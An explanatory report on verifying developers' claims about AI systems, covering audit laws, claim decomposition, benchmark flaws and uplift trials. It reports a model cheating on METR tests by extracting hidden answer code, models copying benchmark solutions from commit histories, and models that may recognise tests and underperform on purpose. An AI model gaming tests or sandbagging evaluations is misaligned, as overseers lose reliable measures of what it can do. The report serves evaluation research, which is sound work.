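# How verifiable claims about AI systems and their safeguards are, and whether assessors rate verifiability consistently

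## What it means for a claim about an AI system to be verifiable

Companies that build AI systems publish many claims about what their models can do, what the models will refuse to do, and how the company guards them against theft or misuse. Verifiability is the extent to which somebody could find out whether such a claim is true. The idea comes from safety engineering and arms control, and a large group of researchers set it out for AI in 2020. It has since become part of law, because legislators, investors and foreign governments have to act on what developers tell them and mostly cannot inspect the companies themselves.

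Executives at Cruise, the self-driving car company owned by General Motors, repeatedly said that its vehicles had "Level 4 autonomy", a claim that ended up in court. Level 4 is a grade in a published taxonomy from SAE, an engineering standards body. It means roughly that the car does all the driving within set conditions without relying on a person to take over. A passer-by could see that nobody sat in the driver's seat, but that does little to show whether the car met this definition. Testing the claim also takes, most likely, the company's own records of when its staff intervened remotely. An investor could look up the definition but didn't have those records.

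Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026), in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, recount what a federal court in Michigan made of the matter in March 2025. The executives had also called the cars "fully driverless", and Cruise argued that the two phrases were interchangeable. The court disagreed. Reasonable investors would have taken "fully driverless" to mean only that no safety driver was in the car, so those statements could not support the suit. "Level 4" had a technical definition against which the court could measure what the company had said, and that part of the case went forward. (This was a ruling on a motion to dismiss. It decided that the investors could sue, and left open whether anyone had misled them.)

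In this report, a claim is a single statement about an AI system or safeguard that could be true or false, considered apart from the surrounding text. A safeguard is a measure meant to prevent or limit harm, such as a filter or the security around a model's weights (the learned numbers that define the model). Verification is checking a particular claim. Verifiability is how far a named party with stated access could establish whether the claim is true.

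### Truth, disclosure, repetition and risk

Under that definition, whether a claim is verifiable does not depend on whether it is true. Suppose a developer truthfully says that no outsider has ever copied its model's weights. The evidence is in internal access logs that the public cannot see, so the claim is close to unverifiable for the public. By contrast, a false claim can be very easy to check. If a company lists Welsh among the languages its model supports but the model cannot produce a sentence of it, any Welsh speaker who tries the model will find that the claim is false.

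Disclosure does not guarantee verifiability either. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) lists the sorts of claims developers make, and the last and broadest is "we will act in a way that aligns with society's interests". A company could publish that promise with every internal memo behind it, and a reader still could not say what observation would show that the company had broken it. Most of the other examples are promises too. A promise becomes true or false only as time passes, so an assessor today can check only a narrower statement, such as that the company has so far followed its published rules on data use.

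Reproducibility is easily confused with verifiability, but reproducing a result does not always verify the claim based on it. If a laboratory reruns a published benchmark and gets the same score, it has verified a claim about the score. If the developer claimed that the model writes secure software, the laboratory now has the same evidence as the developer, and it still has to determine how well that evidence supports the claim. Some claims can also be verified without reproducing anything. For example, nobody can rerun a road accident, but investigators can often establish what happened from records.

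Risk, meaning how likely and how severe a harm is, can be a reason to want a claim checked, but it doesn't affect whether anyone can check it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, passed in May 2026, requires the largest developers to publish the languages a new model supports and a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. (The Act counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage.) Anyone can test the list of languages. The risk assessment matters far more, but an outsider can verify almost nothing from a summary of it.

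### Who is checking, and what they may see

One party may be able to verify a claim that another cannot, so a claim should be called verifiable only with a statement of who can verify it. In October 2023, one of Cruise's cars struck a pedestrian and dragged her roughly 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact. Federal and state rules required the company to report what had actually happened, but according to Pao and colleagues, the full account reached the public only after California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's permit. Until then, a regulator entitled to incident reports could test Cruise's public statement, but a newspaper reader could not.

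Illinois law gives independent auditors more access than it gives the public. Under the Act, an auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes, but the developer may impose confidentiality, restrict note-taking and copying, and require the auditor to read the documents on the developer's premises. The public gets a high-level summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. As the Act is worded, the state's emergency management agency and attorney general also get a redacted copy, and any unredacted copy they receive is exempt from freedom of information requests.

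If a developer claims to protect its unreleased model weights against theft by its own staff, an auditor can read the access rules and compare them with what people do. The public can't do this, and can only check a different claim, that a competent and disinterested auditor looked and was satisfied. To help the public judge that, the Illinois General Assembly requires the audit report to name the people who carried out the audit, describe its method and the nature of the information reviewed, disclose conflicts of interest, and carry the lead auditor's signature. Developers must also describe what kind of material they have redacted and why, as far as they can without revealing what the redactions protect. These disclosures help readers decide how far to trust the auditor, but don't let them repeat the check.

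The party checking a claim may also be a state. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) defines verifiability as the extent to which states in an agreement can tell whether the others are complying, and the political feasibility of such agreements can depend on it. Verification between states is hard because a foreign government may have strong reasons to doubt what it is told, and the state under inspection has strong reasons not to let it in. Even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, Harack and colleagues concluded that states could verify rules on AI development and deployment in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would install narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centres and use a separate data centre, verified by both sides, to run checks without exposing the underlying data. They were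 much less hopeful about verifying detailed rules for AI in mobile devices in sensitive domains such as weapons, where the political obstacles are severe.

So whether a claim is verifiable depends on who is checking it and what access they have. The Cruise example shows that a verifiability rating means very little without a named party.

### The 2020 report on verifiable claims

Much of this vocabulary goes back to a report that Brundage and his co-authors, who came from OpenAI, Google, universities and policy institutes, published on 16 April 2020. Some of them had held a workshop in April 2019 to collect ideas for it.

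*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* responded to a wave of ethics statements. More than 80 AI organisations, including Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, had announced principles for responsible development. The principles were not binding, people outside a company had little means of telling whether it followed its own, and critics had begun to speak of "ethics washing". The paper drew a comparison with air travel, arguing that passengers trust an aircraft manufacturer because of the technologies, norms, laws and institutions that support safety, not because of the manufacturer's publicity. AI lacked most of these supports. The paper added that recent crashes had shown even aviation's arrangement to be imperfect.

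Brundage and colleagues proposed that developers make claims that others could hold them to. They defined verifiable claims as "falsifiable statements for which evidence and arguments can be brought to bear" on how likely they are to be true. They distinguished this from formal verification, which seeks mathematical proof that a system has some property. Most claims about AI development will never be provable in that way. The definition doesn't specify who should be able to check a claim or give a scale for rating how verifiable it is, although the rest of the report describes many different parties, such as a user with sensitive documents to translate, a regulator tracing the cause of a crash, and an academic without the computing power to repeat an experiment.

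The report gives several reasons for wanting verifiable claims. People affected by AI deserve to be able to scrutinise what developers say. Customers and policymakers can raise their standards once they can tell who meets them. The broadest argument concerns competition. A developer that cannot check whether its rivals are taking precautions has a reason to take fewer itself, so unverifiable claims can feed a race in which every developer cuts corners, including those that would rather not. The same reasoning applies to armed states, a parallel the report draws in an appendix on arms control.

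Claims about AI systems are hard to verify because the systems are complicated and varied, many organisations are involved in them, and the speed of development leaves little time to express or examine claims carefully. The authors thought perhaps the most critical obstacle was that claims are often too vague to assess with the limited information available to the public.

Most of the report describes three groups of tools. Institutional tools affect people's incentives and what outsiders can see of their behaviour. They include third-party audits, "red team" exercises that attack a system to find its flaws, bounties for reporting bias or safety problems, and the sharing of information about incidents. Software tools concern particular systems. Audit trails record how a system was developed and what it did, interpretability research tries to explain why a model produces its output, and privacy-preserving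 machine learning lets a developer back up a promise about personal data with technical means. For hardware, the report recommends security features in AI chips, precise measurement of the computing power a project uses, and public funding to give academics enough computing power to test industry's claims.

The report's method for linking a check to a claim comes from the aviation, nuclear and defence industries, where engineers write assurance cases, which are documented arguments that, for example, a power plant is safe. In the version the report describes, known as Claims, Arguments and Evidence, the writer states a claim about the system, gives the evidence, and explains why the evidence should support the claim. Developers' announcements tend to leave out this explanation. A test score, for example, is evidence, but someone still has to argue why it shows that a system is safe.

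The paper acknowledges that some important claims cannot be verified and that the ability to check claims would not by itself make anyone behave responsibly. It also expresses uncertainty about which claims most need checking. It says the field had no established techniques or best practices for audits, which legislators have since taken up. It leaves open who would pay for them and recommends that a task force study these problems.

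### Laws that call for outside checks

Six years later, Illinois made audits compulsory. Its Senate passed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act 52 to 5 and its House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). From 1 January 2028, every large frontier developer must hire an independent third party each year to audit its compliance. The requirement covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and whose corporate group had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Neither the auditor nor the developer may hold a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) says the audit sets Illinois apart from California and New York, whose frontier-model laws require developers to publish and report much the same things but do not require an independent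 audit.

The auditor mainly has to establish whether the developer has substantially complied with the part of the Act that governs its safety framework and published reports, and whether its internal controls are sound. This falls short of testing each statement about a model. But the same part of the Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith, so on its face the audit also covers whether what the developer says is true. How far auditors will take this is unclear until the first audit reports appear. The legislators did intend some checking, since developers must supply their risk summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims".

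California has chosen to regulate the people who check AI systems. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills to do this in September 2026, as CIO Dive reported. The digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes a public registry of AI auditors, which a state agency must set up by 1 January 2029. From that date, no unregistered person may offer, sell or conduct the audits the law covers. Registered auditors must meet standards of independence, may not seek a job with a company while auditing it, and must give that company a report with a signed statement that they followed the law. Members of the public can report misconduct. The other bill, SB 813, directs the same agency to set rules for selecting and regulating independent organisations that assess the risks of AI systems, according to *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*. Registration does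 not show whether two auditors would reach the same view of the same claim.

Among laws outside the United States, Cooley cites the European Union's AI Act, which will require certain high-risk systems to pass conformity assessments, and a Vietnamese law that requires audits and independent testing of high-risk systems before deployment. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to use its power under the AI Act to evaluate general-purpose models itself.

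Private lawsuits also put pressure on companies that make claims about AI. Pao and colleagues cite a count of 16 securities class actions over AI in 2025, up from 7 in 2023. They expect the new disclosure laws to give plaintiffs more material, since each report a company files can be compared with what its executives say in public. They are partners at Cooley, a law firm that advises technology companies, and some of their advice would make claims easier to verify while some would make them harder. They recommend documenting the factual basis for every claim about AI before making it, which is close to what the 2020 report asked for. They also recommend searching public statements for words such as "all" and "fully", and using plain, non-technical language that a court is less likely to measure against a standard definition. Courts often treat general talk of safety and responsibility as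 puffery, so a developer that follows this advice is safest from a lawsuit when its public claims are too vague to test.

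## Breaking a disclosure into claims that can be checked

A developer's disclosure is usually running text, and a single paragraph may contain a test score, a promise and a reassurance. These have to be checked in different ways, so an assessor needs to split the paragraph into separate statements rather than give it one rating. The assessor then identifies exactly what each statement is about, separates measurements from the developer's conclusions, and writes down the observation that would prove the statement false.

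### Isolating the statements

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks, has a passage on what the company will publish about major releases. Samadi (2026), in *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation*, counts three claims in it: one about transparency, one about governance, and a conditional one about disclosing safeguards. Even a single sentence can contain several claims. *Averaging Bias* (2026) reports that automatically splitting over 10,000 sentences from two collections of summaries gave about five separate statements per sentence. Those were ordinary summaries, not AI disclosures, but in either case a false statement can be missed among true ones. According to *CREDENCE* (2026), checks on one set of scientific claims mostly went wrong because several true parts masked a single false one.

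Research on automated fact-checking offers some tests for how finely to divide a disclosure into claims. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) requires that nobody could split a claim further without losing meaning, that it stay faithful to the original, and that a reader could judge it without the surrounding text. It also requires every claim to be verifiable. An assessor of verifiability can't apply that last requirement, because dropping the unverifiable claims would leave 100% of the remaining claims verifiable, whatever the developer wrote.

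### Version, scope, threshold and conditions

Google DeepMind published an argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers never intended. Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on it, and *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that several of its terms were unclear. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers defined it as a single incident causing losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. They could not tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its tools, memory and guardrails. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant deployment to a few research teams or to all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees.

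Reviewers who filled those gaps differently would be checking different claims under the same wording. The gaps appeared even in a document that the reviewers called unusually explicit compared with most public justifications for releasing a model.

An assessor therefore adds the missing details to each claim: which version of the model, in which products, against what threat, measured against what threshold, and under what test conditions. These conditions include whether the safeguards were on, which is easy to overlook. If a filter was running, the test measured the whole product, and a low rate of harmful answers may have little to do with the model itself. If the developer left out a detail, the assessor should write "not stated" rather than guess. Samadi gives little or no credit for unreported work because readers of the public document cannot see it, even though it may exist inside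 the company.

### What somebody measured and what the developer concludes

OpenAI's report on its GPT-4o model includes the heading "Persuasion Score: Medium". *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) traces how OpenAI reached that rating. OpenAI compared the model's text and speech with persuasion by humans and judged the results against preregistered thresholds. It rated voice as low risk, but text "marginally" crossed into medium, and the overall label followed the text result. An assessor can separate this into at least three claims: the measured effects, the statement that they cross the threshold, and the implied claim that the threshold is sensible, which could be false even if the arithmetic is correct.

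*Validating Claims About AI*, a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, September 2025), turns this step into questions that a non-specialist can ask. It advises policymakers to establish what exactly a developer claims, what it tested, and whether the test supports the claim. The brief distinguishes a criterion, which can be measured directly, such as accuracy at arithmetic, from a construct, which is abstract, such as intelligence.

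The main example is GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions on which experts with PhDs score only 65%. Suppose a model does well on it.

- That it can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry is, for the most part, a fair conclusion.
- That it can answer graduate-level questions across the specialised sciences needs more evidence, for instance from medicine or engineering, and from questions with open-ended answers.
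- That it has general reasoning ability is largely unsupported, since the test contains no logical puzzles or philosophical arguments, or anything else from outside science.

To decide whether a test matches a claim, the brief suggests five further questions. Does the test cover all the relevant cases? Do its results agree with an already validated standard? Does it measure the trait it is meant to measure? Do the results carry over to other settings? Have its designers considered what happens when people act on the score? Salaudeen and colleagues call their own marks for GPQA subjective, so two careful people could presumably answer these questions differently. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), the longer paper behind the brief, adds that a flawed test can still support a narrower claim. This is a good reason to split a broad claim before dismissing it, since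 a narrower claim within it may be sound.

### Descriptive and normative claims

A descriptive claim reports a result, such as a score on a test. A normative claim is a judgement about that result, for example that the model is safe enough or that the developer has adequately mitigated a risk. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, require more evidence from papers that make normative claims about the most capable models. Under the proposal, a claim counts as normative if a paper's abstract, conclusion or policy section uses it to argue that a model may be released, has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or has adequate safeguards.

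They sort safety claims into five types and list the artefacts (materials and records) needed to evaluate each. In the table, a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it should refuse.

| Claim type | Example | Artefacts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness evaluation | The model refuses 94% of harmful prompts in the HarmBench test set | Prompts, rules for judging the answers, scoring guide, model version |
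| Alignment reduction | Training on human feedback cuts toxic output by 80% against the base model | Training settings, the reward model that scored answers during training, the evaluation pipeline, the base model |
| Red-team summary | An external red team found no added help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons above a threshold | Test protocol, the threshold and the reasons for it, what the test set covered |
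| Controllability | The model, trained on a written set of principles, refuses 99% of jailbreak variants | The jailbreaks, the principles, scoring guide, model version |
| Risk-card summary | The model poses low risk to critical infrastructure | Scope and method of the evaluation, raters' qualifications, scoring criteria |

The types sort claims by the kind of evidence involved, not by whether they are descriptive or normative. Taken alone, "refuses 94% of harmful prompts" is descriptive, while "poses low risk" is normative on any reading. Under the rule about use, the 94% figure becomes normative once a developer cites it as grounds for release. That rule works for deciding which papers need scrutiny. When an assessor is splitting a text into claims, it is better to list the figure and the conclusion separately, because someone can rerun the test even if nobody can settle whether 94% is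 enough.

The proposal's main tool is a claim inventory, a list that authors would submit with their paper. For each safety claim, they would state its scope, the artefacts needed to evaluate it, how openly they can share those artefacts (using the proposal's three tiers), and what remains uncertain. Under scope, they would have to identify the system tested, which might be an early training version, a version with deliberately weakened refusals, or the product that customers use. They would also have to state whether the test ran offline or in live use, and which other components were running.

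Vishwarupe and colleagues fill in an inventory for an imaginary model. One claim is that the model stays below a set level of danger on 2,400 weapons-related prompts. According to the scope entry, the test used a launch candidate with weakened refusals and all other safety systems off, and did not let the model act as an agent using tools. In another entry, training "reduces" the refusal rate from 71% to 94%. The verb must be a mistake, since the rate rose, and such mistakes are much easier to spot in a list of single claims than in a paragraph. The inventory is still a proposal, and Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge that it needs testing in practice.

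### Writing down what would prove the claim false

After separating the claims, the assessor notes for each one an observation that would show it to be false. This step applies the falsifiability requirement in Brundage and colleagues' 2020 definition of a verifiable claim. It also shows when a claim may stop being true. DeepMind's argument relied on Gemini lacking certain abilities. Its reviewers pointed out that some of these, such as awareness of its own situation, make a product more useful, so the company would be working to add them. They wanted the document to state what observed behaviour would invalidate the argument.

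In an invented example, a developer announces that "our safeguards robustly prevent misuse for biological weapons". The same document later describes a filter, a test of it, an exercise with outside testers, and the company's conclusion. The assessor divides this into four claims.

| Claim | What would prove it false | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| The filter runs on all traffic to version 2 of the model | One request that reached the model unfiltered | An auditor with system logs |
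| The filter blocks at least 95% of a named set of 2,000 prompts | A rerun in which it blocks fewer than 1,900 | Anyone with the prompts and access to the filter |
| Outside testers found no general bypass in 400 hours | A tester's record of finding one, or records showing fewer hours | The testers, or an auditor with their reports |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | No single observation | Nobody, by observation alone |

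Someone could check every claim in the table except the one about acceptable risk, but a member of the public could not check most of them. A general bypass is one technique that defeats the safeguards across most harmful questions. The claim that testers found none in 400 hours would remain true even if someone found one an hour later, so it is a much weaker claim than "robustly prevent."

Whether the remaining risk is acceptable is a judgement. Two people could agree on how well the filter works, and even on the odds of an attack, and still disagree about how much danger the model's benefits justify or who should decide. A later attack wouldn't settle the disagreement, because people who accept a small risk know that the harm sometimes happens. The assessor can still check related factual claims. If the company says its safety committee compared a written risk estimate with a written limit,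 an auditor can ask for both documents. DeepMind has argued that society, not the company, should decide which harms count as severe. The outside reviewers replied that the company must still state what scale of harm its argument covers. A developer that calls a risk acceptable must likewise state the scale of harm it means.

The assessor could not have written this table if the invented document had contained only the slogan. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) treats it as a fault when a split adds a claim that the original text does not state, omits one, or leaves several joined together. An assessor who added the filter and the 95% from general knowledge of the industry would be rating a better claim than the developer made.

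### When two assessors split the same text differently

Suppose one assessor uses the four claims in the table. Three can be checked by somebody, so the assessor reports that 75% of the disclosure's claims are checkable. A second assessor divides the same text into two claims. The first is that the filter runs on all traffic and blocks 95% of the test set. The second is that outside testers found no general bypass, so the remaining risk is acceptable. Because the second claim includes a judgement, all of it counts as uncheckable, and this assessor reports 50%. The assessors agree about every underlying fact, and the gap of 25 percentage points comes only from how they divided the text into claims.

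Splitting claims more finely can also make a developer's disclosure look more verifiable without adding any information. If an assessor divides the claim about traffic into separate claims for the website, the phone app and the programming interface, five of six claims are checkable, or 83%. *Core* (2024) describes the same weakness in scores for factual accuracy. A model asked for a biography of Joe Biden can get a perfect score by repeating ten times that Biden is a human.

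There seems to be little direct evidence on how differently people split AI disclosures into claims, but related work suggests that the way a text is split affects the results of checking it. Wanner and colleagues applied several automatic splitting methods to the same machine-written biographies, 500 from each of 12 language models. Depending on the method, the average number of pieces that matched the biography's text ranged from 20 to 42, and the share of pieces that an outside source supported also varied.

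Human annotators agree more closely, at least on the number of claims. In *Towards Full-Text Scholarly Argument Mining using Entity-Anchored Claim Extraction* (2026), people splitting sentences from scientific papers agreed on the number of claims in 93% of the cases they shared. They agreed much less about the content, scoring about 0.65 on what each claim was about and 0.46 on the predicate, the part that says what the subject does, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Disagreement about the predicate is worrying for safeguards, because the predicate distinguishes "reduces" from "prevents". *VISTA* (2025) reports closer agreement for chatbot conversations. On average, 75% of the distinct claims that either of two annotators listed appeared on both lists. But these annotators were editing a list drawn up by software, which probably made their answers more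 similar.

The practical remedy might be for assessors to agree on one list of claims before they rate anything. Any later difference would then come from their ratings, and if they publish the list, readers can see which claims the percentage covers. Assessors could also weight claims by importance, as *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) proposes for factual accuracy. That would stop three trivial claims from counting for more than a serious one, but the assessors would then have to agree on the weights as well.

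## Checking claims about what a model can or cannot do

How well a claim about capability can be tested depends largely on whether the developer says that the model can do something or that it can't. If a company says its model can solve a given programming problem, one genuine success that other people can repeat proves the claim. If the company says its model cannot write a certain kind of malware, a tester who fails to get the malware out of it has shown only that those attempts failed. A claim that a model lacks a capability, a tendency or a hidden objective is an absence claim, and no finite number of failed attempts to find it can prove the claim.

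### What 300 failures show

Failures still provide some evidence of a model's limits. Suppose a tester asks a model to carry out a dangerous task 300 times and it fails every time. If its true success rate were p, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. At a success rate of 1%, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A higher success rate would make 300 failures even less likely, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 1%. As a rule of thumb, when every trial fails, the bound is 3 divided by the number of trials. Lowering it to one in a million would take about three million failures.

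A bound of 1% may be little comfort. If the true rate were 1%, someone who tried 300 times would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, and a million attempts would produce about 10,000 successes.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If the tester ran 30 prompts ten times each, and the model always fails on certain wordings, the 300 runs may hold little more information than 30 independent trials, and 30 failures only bound the rate at about 10%. Even with independent trials, the bound applies only to the tasks, prompts and tools that the tester tried. The 300 failures are a poor guide to how an attacker would do with a cleverer prompt or better software around the model.

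Claims that a model can do something are easier to check than claims that it cannot, but the model may have succeeded by cheating or because it saw the answer during training. Even a genuine success supports only a narrow claim, as Salaudeen and colleagues argued about GPQA.

### Scoring, set-up and faulty questions

In June 2026 the research organisation METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and got three very different results. METR measures a model's "50% time horizon", which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR gave the model over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

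GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated in tests by METR (2026), which defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software, and the estimate depended on how METR counted the attempts that involved cheating.

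| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

Each rule has a drawback. A model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting cheating attempts as failures may understate its ability. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the middle interval extends beyond five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. An assessor can still verify a claim that includes the scoring rule, such as "11.3 hours on this set of tasks, with cheating counted as failure", but "a time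 horizon of 11.3 hours" is too vague to check.

The software around a model, which testers call a harness, can matter as much as the scoring. It passes the model its inputs, carries out its actions and controls how much of the earlier conversation the model can see. The ARC Prize foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, its set of simple turn-based games whose rules the player has to work out. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, where it carries forward only the notes it selects. It scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter, well above its best result with the standard harness.

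OpenAI had already complained about the standard harness in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history grew long. Changing these two settings raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. No leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of one of these games, so an observer could easily have concluded that such models were unable to play it. With the new settings, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels.

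OpenAI has an interest in settings that suit its own models, though it says its customers get the same settings. ARC Prize now reports both results, because the standard harness compares models from different companies under identical conditions, while the adapter shows how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. For a claim that a model cannot do something, the more generous set-up is usually the relevant one, since anyone trying to misuse the model will look for the tools that get the most out of it.

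People easily lose track of these conditions when they repeat a score. Many reports set Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that only the lower figure came from the standard harness. TNW admits that its own coverage had made the same comparison. With the standard harness for both models, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. OpenAI's launch page also quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize as saying that Astra beat the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of levels. The quote doesn't mention the harness, but ARC Prize's own post attributes the figure to the adapter.

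Sometimes benchmark problems are faulty. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems on which developers have competed since 2024. A model writes a fix for each problem, and automatic tests check whether it works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, most often tests that reject correct solutions. In one case the tests require a function name that is not in the problem description, so a correct fix that uses another name fails.

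The 59.4% applies only to problems that OpenAI selected because a model struggled with them. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set, and the audit didn't cover the other 362. But even 16% is a lot when the best published score was 80.9%, so many of the remaining failures probably had more to do with the tests than with the models.

The same audit also found that scores can overstate what a model can do. Every leading model that OpenAI examined could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks, so the models had evidently seen those tasks in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors thought almost impossible to solve from the description alone. A single score can therefore fail to show capabilities that a model has, because some tests are flawed, and suggest ones that it lacks, because it trained on the answers.

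OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. An automated pipeline, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by software engineers found 249. That leaves between 482 and 531 sound tasks. The best models were passing 80.3% of all the tasks, or about 587, so they must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Some of the broken tasks have tests so loose that an incomplete fix can pass. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models were copying solutions from the projects' commit histories, the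 logs of past changes to the code.

Rerunning either benchmark would not reveal these faults. Someone has to read the questions, which in both audits took several experienced engineers for each task reviewed.

### Testing whether a model helps people

Some of the most serious claims are about what people can do with a model's help. For instance, a developer may say that its model gives a novice no meaningful assistance in making a biological weapon. Testing the model alone can't settle this, because a model may be able to give correct instructions that the person using it still fails to carry out in the lab. The direct check is an experiment that compares people who have access to the model with people who don't.

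Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report the largest public experiment of this kind. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked alone on five laboratory tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks.

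Four people in the group with models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial is weak evidence about whether the models helped. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. They calculated that, at the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

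The researchers then pooled the data from all the tasks, in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Other results also hint at some benefit, so the lack of a significant difference does not show that models gave no help. In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% in the other group. The group with models also had a larger share of people get through each of 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

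The trial took 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a biosafety laboratory. Participants attended 37 sessions on average, for a total of about 22,600 hours, and Hong and colleagues paid them by the hour. The trial ran from June to August 2025 and the paper appeared in February 2026, so a developer can't cite it as a test of a model released since. It also doesn't show what more practised users, trained biologists or people with specialised biology software could do, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as an estimate of the worst case.

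### Models that recognise a test

All of these checks assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. A model that can tell the two apart might behave better in tests, or deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities. This matters much less for claims that a model has a capability, because a model that completes a dangerous task during a test can do the task, whether or not it detected the test. But if a model recognised all 300 trials as tests and failed them all, the 1% bound applies only to its behaviour in tests.

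In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model which were which. They scored the answers by the probability that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest in the study (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) scored highest. The study has no figures for the later GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra.

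These scores are somewhat uncertain. Li and colleagues found that every model they asked judged sessions produced by Claude models to be more like real use, which can change the rankings if researchers don't correct for it. Asking a model outright whether a session is a test should also give a higher figure than measuring how often it recognizes tests unprompted, if it answers honestly. Nobody has yet tested whether models answer honestly.

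A model may also recognise a test without acting on it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' behaviour changes little when they say they are being tested. That is somewhat reassuring, although a model may recognise a test without saying so. The same paper mentions an outside evaluator who declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. Such an assessment judges whether a model's goals and behaviour match what its developer intends. Li and colleagues recommend that developers publish a recognition score beside each safety result, so that readers can see which absence claims rest on tests the model could easily spot.

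### Hidden objectives and evidence from inside the model

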